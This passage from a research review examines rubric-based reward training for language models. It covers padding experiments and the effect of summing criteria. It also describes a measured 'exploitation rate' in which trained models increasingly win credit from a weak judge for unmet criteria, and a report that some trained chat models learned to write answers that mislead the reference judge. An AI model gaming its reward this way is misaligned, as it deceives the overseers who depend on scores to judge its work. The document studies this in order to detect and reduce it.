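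Even equally weighted criteria may have unequal influence, because a judge that reports its confidence instead of a plain yes or no may score answers far apart on one criterion and close together on another. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers, then adds up the results as usual. This improved the ranking of answers, whereas giving every criterion exactly the same influence made it worse for one judge, reducing the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent. However, the paper defines the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer truly satisfies, so an answer with many minor points would still rank above one with only the essential point.

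## Whether padding raises scores and shortening restores quality

The four explanations predict different results from changing a report's length and content separately. If judges favour length, padding a report should raise its score. If long reports score well because they contain more, padding should not raise the score, and deleting content should lower it a lot. If the problem comes from summing separate criteria, forcing a model to write less should barely improve its answers, because easy criteria still add as much to the score as essential ones. If the problem is that rubrics leave out faults, the prediction is less definite, because a length limit supplies only one of the missing penalties.

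Researchers have tested padding on finished research reports. The training experiments on shortening use single medical and scientific answers.

### Longer financial reports score higher

The benchmark *RubricAtlas* draws its criteria from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports, which 64 institutions issued between January and September 2026. The researchers sorted the reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and used language models to extract the questions that reports of each type repeatedly answer. One question is which verifiable capabilities give a company an advantage over its peers and whether that advantage can last. Each question breaks down into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the report names competing firms and whether it gives comparable figures for them.

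Ten research agents each attempted 99 tasks, and one run failed, leaving 989 reports. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, scored every report from 0 to 100. For each question, each judge selected the passages that addressed it, then applied the checks only to those passages. The score measures whether an analysis is present, not whether it is correct.

Longer reports scored higher, by 9.2 points per unit of log length under DeepSeek and 5.7 under GPT. If $b$ is that rate, the expected gain from lengthening a report from $L_1$ to $L_2$ is

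$$\Delta S = b\,\ln\frac{L_2}{L_1}$$

so a report twice as long would score about 6.4 points higher under DeepSeek and 4.0 higher under GPT.

The estimate accounts for average differences between agents and between tasks, unlike the correlations from Sharma and colleagues. It still can't show that length causes the gain, because an agent that finds more will usually write more. When the researchers also accounted for the number of web pages the agent had read, DeepSeek's rate fell only slightly, to 8.6.

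Length also affects which agent looks best. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the longest reports and came first under both judges. But when reports on the same task were within 20 per cent of each other in length, Claude Opus 5.5 won 52 per cent of the time under DeepSeek, while GLM-5.3 won 60 per cent.

### Adding and deleting text

The researchers then edited 30 of the reports, from ten tasks and three agents. They made each report 40 per cent longer by adding either text from an unrelated kind of financial report or copies of its own paragraphs. The table shows the change in score, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

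| Added text | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Duplicated | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

These figures compare the padded reports with a second scoring of the unedited ones. DeepSeek scored the unedited reports 2.5 points lower the second time, so comparing against the first scoring would make padding seem to lower DeepSeek's scores.

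Deletion had a much larger effect. The researchers removed every passage that answered one question and rescored the whole report. On the 27 questions they analysed, the average score for the affected question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 under DeepSeek and from 0.57 to 0.19 under GPT. Scores on questions that shared none of the deleted text moved by about 0.03, about as much as when the report was unchanged. The reports therefore lost credit for the missing analysis, not simply for being shorter.

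Together, these results suggest that long reports score well because they contain more information. They are also evidence against a large preference for length itself, at least in judges that work through specific checks.

A small effect of length on scores remains possible. At the rates above, making a report 40 per cent longer should add 3.1 points under DeepSeek and 1.9 under GPT. DeepSeek's interval for duplicated text excludes a gain of 3.1, but its interval for irrelevant text just includes it. Both of GPT's intervals include 1.9, so length alone could explain the whole association between length and score under GPT. With 30 reports, the researchers conclude that they can rule out only effects above about 3 points.

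An effect of that size would matter, because the agents that DeepSeek ranked third to seventh were only 1.5 points apart. An even smaller effect could matter in training, because GRPO can make a behavior routine if it gives a slight but consistent advantage.

The scoring procedure also makes it easy to keep these two kinds of padding from raising scores. A judge selecting passages about an oil company's advantages is unlikely to select a paragraph about an unrelated subject, and a duplicated paragraph can't pass the same check twice. Neither safeguard applies when a judge reads a whole report and gives an overall impression.

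### Empty text on the right topic

The researchers acknowledge that they did not test empty text on the report's own topic. This is the most important case for superficial breadth. In a report on electric buses, a model trained on a coverage reward has an incentive to write that "noise is also an important consideration", but none to add a page about hospital catering. A judge looking for material on noise would select that sentence, which might then pass a loosely worded check.

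The closest test of whether padding raises scores uses very short texts. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, studied a scoring system built on GPT-5 models that grades students from 1 to 5 on how they would handle a difficult situation at work or in their studies. Walsh and Ivan added different kinds of text to 545 answers and scored them again.

| Added text | Average words | Average score |
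|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 62 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about acting respectfully and without judgement | 66 | 3.28 |

Restating the situation made answers 77 per cent longer and left the score almost unchanged. The stock sentence added only 12 words but raised the score by 0.17. It would fit almost any question in the test, yet it describes behaviour that the system rewards. This suggests that padding raises the score more when it contains something the system rewards than when it only repeats the topic.

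*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar contrast in medical answers. Naming a concrete item earned 7.3 points, while naming the general topic earned nothing. Naming the item also lowered the share of answers that passed a separate redundancy check by 17 percentage points, so the reward rose as the answers became more padded.

The researchers also tested whether the position of correct but unrequested detail mattered by either appending it to the answer or working it in. Among 35 medical cases in which the two versions were similar in length, the reward rose by 41.4 points when the detail was appended and 40.3 when it was worked in. In 108 science cases, the gains were 19.5 and 18.4. The reward thus depends mainly on what detail is added, even when the user does not need it.

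A judge may correctly find more content in a longer report that is still worse for the person who asked. This complicates the view that long reports score well because they contain more. Ordinary criteria that check whether content is present don't distinguish content the reader needs from content they don't, as we would expect if rubrics leave out faults.

### Medical answers with half the response limit

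The researchers tested whether length itself causes the damage by retraining their 4-billion-parameter model on the same summed reward with the response limit halved from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens. The average answer length fell from 11,700 to 6,800 characters, but appropriateness, the score on the physicians' criteria, rose only from 26.0 to 27.1, far below the starting model's 54.1.

Shortening recovered about one of the 28 points lost in training, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Coverage fell only from 32.1 to 30.4, so the shorter answers kept most of what the criteria rewarded. This fits the earlier argument that a length limit can remove explanation while keeping brief mentions, although the researchers did not examine what the shorter answers had lost.

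ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones, at 9,800 characters, but scored higher for appropriateness, at 36.8. Length alone cannot explain the difference.

But at 6,800 characters, the experiment's shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's, which averaged about 3,000. They may have remained too long for a worried parent or an injured driver.

It is also unclear whether the run with the halved limit tested only a cap or a length penalty as well. Every run deducted reward from very long answers. Under the usual limit, the deduction began at 4,096 tokens and reached half a point at 8,192. If the researchers kept the same 4,096-token range when they halved the limit, the deduction would have begun with the first token. That would explain why the average length fell to roughly 1,700 tokens, far below the new limit.

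The training judge may also have given longer answers some credit that a stricter judge would not. In one training run, a judge from the same family as the training judge scored the shortened answers 2.8 points lower for coverage than the longer ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them only 0.7 points lower.

### An equal limit when answering

In a separate test, the researchers had the trained models answer again, without further training, under a limit of 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared each pair of answers twice without a rubric, with the order swapped the second time. Among pairs where it picked the same winner both times, it chose the answer from the model trained with ProRubric over the one from the model trained with the summed reward in 83 per cent of medical pairs and 79 per cent of science pairs.

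This supports the view that adding up criteria is at fault, because combining them differently gave better answers under the same length limit. It does not show that shortening helps, since both models had the limit and the test did not include the starting model.

The limit may also have helped ProRubric. It allows perhaps 8,000 characters, less than either model's usual average in medicine. It would have cut off many answers from both models, but probably more from the model trained on the sum, which normally wrote longer answers. A judge could prefer ProRubric's answer partly because it was more likely to be finished. The researchers note that an equal limit does not make the answers equal in length.

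### Keeping the model close to its starting point

The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting point. In simplified form, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a length penalty, this one applies to any change in how the model writes.

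| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Sum: characters | Sum: appropriateness | Sum: coverage | ProRubric: characters | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,700 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 9,800 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 12,700 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 9,100 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 12,300 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 4,900 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 4,100 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 3,300 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

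With the summed reward and a weak penalty of 0.01, the model wrote about four times as much as the starting model but scored only one point higher on coverage. A penalty of 0.04 restored most of the lost appropriateness, but coverage was less than two points above the starting model's 26.6. The researchers conclude that the penalty helped only by stopping the model from learning.

A length penalty of 0.01 halved the length of ProRubric's answers. They kept almost four points of the coverage gain and scored only six points below the starting model for appropriateness. The penalty thus worked much better with grouped criteria, which again suggests that the way the reward combines criteria matters.

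Before the test, the researchers required ProRubric to lead in appropriateness by at least 10 points at a strength of 0.005 and by at least 5 at 0.04. It led by 11.1 points at 0.005 and 4.3 at 0.04, so it met only the first requirement.

These runs also don't rule out an effect of length. Every row with appropriateness above 45 has answers shorter than 5,000 characters, and halving the response limit never brought answers below that length. The KL penalty changes content and length together, so it is unclear which of the two restored quality.

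### Changing the weights

Another possibility is that the rubric gives too little weight to essential criteria. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria they classed as critical, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and turned requests for needless tests into small penalties. With the results still added up, appropriateness was 25.3, slightly below the 26.0 for the original weights, and the average answer grew to 12,400 characters.

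This counts against the idea that better weights can fix a summed score. It is weaker evidence about faults missing from the criteria, because the new penalties covered only 2.6 per cent of the criteria and none concerned padding.

The criterion described earlier, which asked for a direct answer within the question's scope, tests that idea better. With the summed reward, it produced a gain of about eight points, although answers were only 9 per cent shorter, at 10,600 characters. Halving the response limit had achieved much less, despite removing far more text. Describing the fault in a rubric can apparently improve answers in ways that a length limit does not.

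The judge did not apply this criterion very accurately, however. It did respond to padding, failing 54 per cent of the starting model's answers before the researchers added rubric terms to them and 82 per cent after. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures among answers with only extra detail and considered 67 per cent of them unwarranted.

The researchers also fine-tuned the starting model on example answers from the same collection, with no reward during training. Each example was the highest-scoring of six attempts under its rubric. Appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3. Picking the best of a few answers with these criteria therefore does not necessarily cause the damage that came from training repeatedly against their sum. The examples may have come from a stronger writer, which would explain some of the improvement.

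### Research reports with a target of 1,200 words

For research reports, the nearest equivalent is a test in which Huang and colleagues reran the seven language models from their common setup on 24 questions, asking each for about 1,200 words. They did not train the models on the new length.

| Model | Words, original | Words, with target | Coverage, original | Coverage, with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
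| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,252 | 1,198 | 49.1% | 43.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,622 | 1,496 | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,899 | 1,350 | 45.1% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,448 | 1,225 | 43.2% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,308 | 1,239 | 36.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 878 | 1,163 | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 643 | 1,035 | 32.1% | 34.0% |

The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 17 points to 11, so length probably accounted for some of the original difference, but most of it remained. Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote reports of almost the same length, but Qwen's coverage was about five points higher.

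The same three models stayed at the top. GLM 5.2 overtook Qwen3.8 Max for first place, and Gemma overtook Qwen3.7 Plus at the bottom. GLM's lead is hard to interpret because GLM exceeded the target by about 300 words, more than any other model.

Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by almost half, but their coverage score fell by only 12 per cent. The longer reports did cover more, but the additional words added much less to the score than the rest. Writing more did not reliably raise coverage, as Qwen3.7 Plus's reports grew by a third and covered less than before.

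Some of these changes may be chance, because the models redid the research as well as the writing. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost five points after a modest cut, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained one. The experiment measured only coverage, not whether the shorter reports were clearer or more useful.

### Human preferences under a word limit

Some human evidence comes from the 2026 round of TREC, NIST's search evaluation. One of its tasks required cited reports of no more than 1,024 words. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes seven agents the team entered.

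Even with the limit, longer reports tended to have higher coverage. Among reports on the same topic, the average rank correlation between length and coverage was 0.42 in the first batch of topics and 0.72 in the second, where a language model had written the list of required facts. The researchers point out that the longer reports also came from differently designed agents.

Human assessors compared two of the agents side by side. In the first batch, they preferred the agent built on GLM-5 for 13 of 17 topics. Its reports averaged 805 words and covered 82 per cent of the listed items, while reports from the agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 951 words and covered 89 per cent. On a question about school safety, the GLM agent covered a third of the items but won 13 of 14 comparisons.

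The assessors' preference was no stronger on topics where the difference in length was larger, so the data do not support the conclusion that people wanted shorter reports. The GLM agent also wrote shorter sentences, averaging 22 words instead of 35, and its reports were easier to read on every topic by a standard formula. The researchers could not separate the effect of readability from that of other differences, such as structure and tone.

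In the second batch, assessors listed the facts a report should contain before they compared the reports. They tended to prefer the GPT agent's reports, though the difference was not statistically significant. Listing facts may have drawn their attention to coverage, but the topics had also changed. A revision error had also cut one of the GLM agent's reports to a single 21-word sentence, which lost all eight of its comparisons.

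### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A better padding test would keep every fact in a report unchanged and vary only the added text. For the bus report, researchers could add 400 words of empty remarks, brief mentions of new subtopics, or useful analysis. They could also condense the original without removing any facts. If the empty remarks raised the score, the judge would be at fault. If only the brief mentions and the analysis raised it, the judge might be applying the criteria correctly, and the problem would be what the criteria accept. Readers would also need to make a decision using each version, to show whether the higher-scoring versions were more useful in practice.

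Such a test would need more than 30 reports. The intervals in the padding experiment extend about two points either side of the estimate. Their width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so narrowing them to half a point either side would take about $30 \times (2/0.5)^2 = 480$ reports of similar variability. The ten agents had already written more than twice that many.

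In a training experiment, researchers would keep the starting model, questions, judge and optimiser the same and compare a summed reward with grouped credit, each with and without criteria that describe padding and shallow coverage. They would adjust the length penalty separately for each reward until the answers had the same average length, because setting the same maximum length does not equalise the averages. One set of runs should match the starting model's length, which the halved response limit failed to do. If the summed reward still produced worse answers at that length, length alone could not explain the damage. If the difference disappeared, a well-chosen length target might be enough.

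## Whether a more accurate judge prevents it

In the bus example, the judge has a 0.6 probability of crediting each passing mention, so three added sentences raise the expected score by 0.18. A stricter judge that credited one mention in ten would cut that gain to 0.03. Shallow coverage might therefore raise scores only because judges apply rubrics carelessly. If so, developers could keep the rubric and the sum and pay for a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on single medical and scientific answers by training the same model with a weak judge and a strong one.

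### How often the two judges were wrong

Before training, the researchers had seven candidate judges grade the starting model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. They compared the verdicts with the majority vote of their three evaluation judges, then chose GPT-OSS-120B as the strong judge and GPT-4o-mini as the weak one. Trainers still use judges like GPT-4o-mini partly because they are much cheaper to run. The table gives errors as a share of all criteria.

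| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o-mini judged about 83 per cent of medical criteria correctly, but the model being trained earns reward only for the criteria that the judge credits, and mistakes make up a larger share of those. If an answer meets 30 of 100 criteria, then at these error rates GPT-4o-mini would miss about 7 of those 30 and wrongly credit about 10 of the other 70. About 10 of its 33 credits would therefore be wrong, or 30 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, about 5 of 32 credits would be wrong, or 16 per cent.

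All seven candidate judges wrongly credited more criteria than they wrongly rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judges' errors, concludes that rubric judges err mostly by crediting criteria that answers do not meet. Part of the imbalance arose because the starting model missed about 70 per cent of the medical criteria, which gave the judges more chances to accept wrongly than to reject wrongly.

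### The exploitation rate

To find out whether training takes advantage of these mistakes, the researchers looked only at what the model had just learned to get credit for. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three evaluation judges reject:

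$$E_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_{i,t} J_{i,t}}{\sum_i w_i N_{i,t}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$. $N_{i,t}$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited at checkpoint $t$, and $J_{i,t}$ is 1 if all three evaluation judges reject it. Both are 0 otherwise.

Suppose the judge starts to credit a bus report with meeting four more criteria, with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. If the evaluation judges all reject the criterion with weight 3 and one of those with weight 1, the rate is 4/10, or 40 per cent. The measure is conservative, because if even one evaluation judge had accepted the criterion with weight 3, the rate would be 10 per cent.

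| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, almost two-thirds of the newly rewarded weight was for criteria that the answers did not meet. The evaluation judges' score for the run's answers rose from about 25 to 38 per cent by step 250 and then stopped improving, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

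The rise in the rate is more informative than its level, because a judge that makes many mistakes will have a high rate even before the model learns anything. The model writes a fresh answer at each checkpoint, so some criteria become newly credited by luck. A rise means the reward has stopped measuring progress, either because the model is getting better at fooling the judge or because it has run out of real improvements, so mistakes make up more of the new credits.

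Results on HealthBench were similar. GPT-4.1 graded answers to 1,000 of its questions. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge kept almost all of its gain.

Larger models had the same problem. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The evaluation judges found that these models met more criteria, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

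### How a passing mention earns credit

The researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 described what the training judge had failed to enforce, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The table illustrates each type with an invented criterion and a sentence that could wrongly get credit for meeting it.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Sentence that gets credit |
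|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Compares both the purchase price and the maintenance cost of the two buses | "Electric buses cost more to buy than diesel buses." |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | States that the depot needs a larger grid connection and explains why | "The council should contact the network operator early." |
| Accepts a related topic for a precise claim | 29.4% | States how much range the buses lose in freezing weather | "Cold weather is an important factor in battery performance." |

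Each sentence leaves out the part that takes research or reasoning. The first sentence gets full credit for half a comparison. In the second, the judge fills in the missing conclusion. In nearly half of the mistakes of this type, the answer made the main claim but left out the required reason, contrast or qualification. The third sentence shows only that the report mentions the subject, and this kind of loose topic matching accounted for 21.1 per cent of all wrong credits. A model trained on such verdicts gets no extra reward for writing the missing part.

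The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. A better judge thus seems to make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three judges whose rejections defined a mistake, so the descriptions don't independently confirm that the training judge was wrong.

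Such cases are still hard for judges. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 judges had balanced accuracies between about 56 and 85 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

A model is also likely to discover passing mentions early. In the experiment with planted biases, Wang and colleagues measured how closely each rewarded feature was tied to real success with an odds ratio:

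$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

where $p$ is the share of successful answers that have the feature and $q$ is the share of unsuccessful ones that do. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and particular words had a ratio of 1.09, and the model began to exploit the words about 360 steps sooner. If 90 per cent of good bus reports and 50 per cent of poor ones mention the grid connection, the ratio for that mention is 9. The researchers had only six cases of exploitation to compare, and none had a ratio close to 9, but the pattern suggests that a model would not need long to learn that mentions pay.

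### A warning signal without an outside judge

Calculating the exploitation rate requires three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs only the rubric and the model in training.

They first show the model the rubric for a question and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how likely the model finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is

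$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(y_j) - \ell_{\text{with}}(y_j)\right]$$

where $y_j$ is one of the $n$ answers and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −1.2 with the rubric and −1.5 without it, the gap is −0.3, which means that each token is typically about a quarter less likely when the model can't see the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the model is coming to write unaided the kind of answer it would write with the rubric in front of it.

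Across the four main runs, the gap and the evaluation judges' score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Both tend to rise during training, so some correlation would appear anyway. The timing of their peaks is better evidence. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, and the evaluation judges' score stopped rising. In every run, the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so that score alone would not have shown any reason to stop training earlier.

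In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap peaked at exactly the right step to stop training for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and 75 steps too early for the largest. Stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points of the evaluation judges' score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training judge's score peaked. The gap was an accurate signal of when to stop, but using it would have improved the score only slightly.

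A more serious limitation is that the signal uses the rubric as its standard, so it can show when a model has stopped learning what the rubric rewards, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of the medical run, even though judges without the rubric had come to prefer the starting model's answers.

Wang and colleagues tried another approach, using an agent to search the inputs, answers and scores in the training logs for signs of exploitation. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the agent flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited a planted bias. These biases rewarded distinctive features such as self-praise, which are probably easier to spot than a gradual loss of depth.

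### What a strong judge leaves unsolved

Answer quality fell less during training with a better judge. Medical answers, rated without the rubric on a scale of 1 to 7, lost 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. (The fall of 1.02 given earlier for the strong judge averages the ratings of all three evaluation judges.) Science answers lost 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Answers also grew less with the strong judge, which may explain part of the benefit.

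The strong judge therefore removed more than half of the damage in medicine and about four-fifths in science. Its remaining mistakes could explain the rest, since at least 15 per cent of its new credits were wrong. But there may be little accuracy left to gain. The researchers compared the judges with medical and science experts, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 out of 100 in both subjects, and the three evaluation judges scored between 79 and 81.

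Stronger evidence is that the evaluation judges mostly preferred the trained model's medical answers only when they had the rubric. If they had used it to supply the reward, they would still have favoured the kind of answer they rated worse overall.

Some of that reward is for passing mentions that the judge correctly credits. Under the grading instructions, an answer meets a criterion that lists examples after "such as" or "including" even if it gives only one of them. A bus report that discusses only fuel would therefore fully satisfy "covers running costs, including fuel, maintenance and driver training", even with a more careful judge, who would follow the same instruction.

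*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also supports the view that an accurate judge is not enough. Training on summed medical criteria raised coverage a little and more than halved appropriateness, as scored by the paper's main judge. When a judge from the same family as the training judge scored the same answers, coverage rose by 17.7 points and appropriateness fell by only 8.2. The choice of judge greatly changed how good the training looked, but coverage rose and appropriateness fell under both. The researchers changed the judge only when evaluating the answers, so they did not test whether training with a stricter one would have reduced the harm.

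### Larger judges and judges that reason

The medical and science experiments used only two training judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared more judges, but on general chat requests and with a single score from 0 to 9 instead of a coverage reward. They treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained chat models on the smaller judges' scores and had the reference judge rate those models' responses.

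When judges gave a score without reasoning first, chat models trained with a larger judge reached a higher peak and took longer to decline. But all of them eventually got worse according to the reference judge, even as the judges they were trained with gave them nearly full marks. Giving the largest of these judges a rubric for each request raised its agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the chat models trained on its scores still declined.

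Judges that reasoned before scoring produced a different result. One with 4 billion parameters had an agreement of only 85.9, slightly lower than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning. Even so, the models trained on its scores kept improving in the reference judge's ratings. However, Liu and colleagues found that these models had learned to write answers that misled the reference judge too.

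A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor predictor of how reliably it will score answers during training. The answers in the test set weren't written to score highly with that judge, whereas training keeps producing new answers and reinforces the ones the judge overrates.

### Specific criteria and stricter judges for research agents

Another way to reduce careless credit is to write criteria that leave the judge less to interpret. Shao and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the criteria written after a web search were specific, as were 52 per cent of those added while DR Tulu was training, compared with 22 per cent of those written without searching. Specific claims in the first two groups were also more often correct, at 97 and 100 per cent, compared with 94 per cent in the third.

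An agent can meet the criterion "discusses the grid connection" from memory, but to meet "states that the upgrade would take two years", it has to find the figure. Specific criteria therefore make it harder to earn credit with a mention, but they don't require any analysis once the agent has the fact. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, about half the weight was already on specific facts, and answers still almost tripled in length. Specific criteria also depend on a careful judge, because a judge that accepts a related topic in place of a precise claim makes the criterion vague again.

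DR Tulu reports signs that its training score was not fully reliable. An agent trained directly from the base model earned a higher reward in training than one that had first learned from example research sessions, but it scored much lower on the benchmarks and made many more tool calls.

Shao and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mismatch. The benchmarks use different rubrics and judges from those used in training. GPT-4.1-mini judged the training reports, and the agent may have learned to satisfy preferences that other judges don't share. A weaker model may also write so few good reports that the judge can distinguish them only by superficial differences. When two runs started from the same model, higher rewards usually went with higher benchmark scores, so the mismatch may apply more to comparisons between different models than to progress within one run. The researchers did not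 have stronger judges recheck the credits awarded in training, so the exploitation rate for DR Tulu is unknown.

Grading the reports again with the same judge would not show whether a more accurate judge prevents length growth and shallow coverage, because a judge can score consistently while repeating the same mistake. When Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the same long answers twice, the averages differed by at most 0.25 points.

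*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tries to make the judge stricter. The judge can use tools, for example to count bullet points exactly. For coverage criteria, its instructions distinguish a superficial mention from partial, adequate, strong and near-ideal treatment, and state that a longer list is not better if its items are generic or repetitive.

How much this helps depends on how much credit each level earns. Suppose the five levels earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 of a criterion's credit. In the bus example, three superficial mentions would then add 0.06 to the score instead of 0.18. Improving the analysis of winter range from adequate to strong would add 0.02, whereas it added nothing under a yes-or-no verdict. The three mentions would still add three times as much as the deeper analysis. The model would have reason to prefer depth only if a superficial mention earned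 almost nothing.

The same instructions limit the judge to the criteria it has been given. If the rubric lists ten subtopics and the council needs only three, a report that covers all ten well will still score highest, however carefully the judge reads it.
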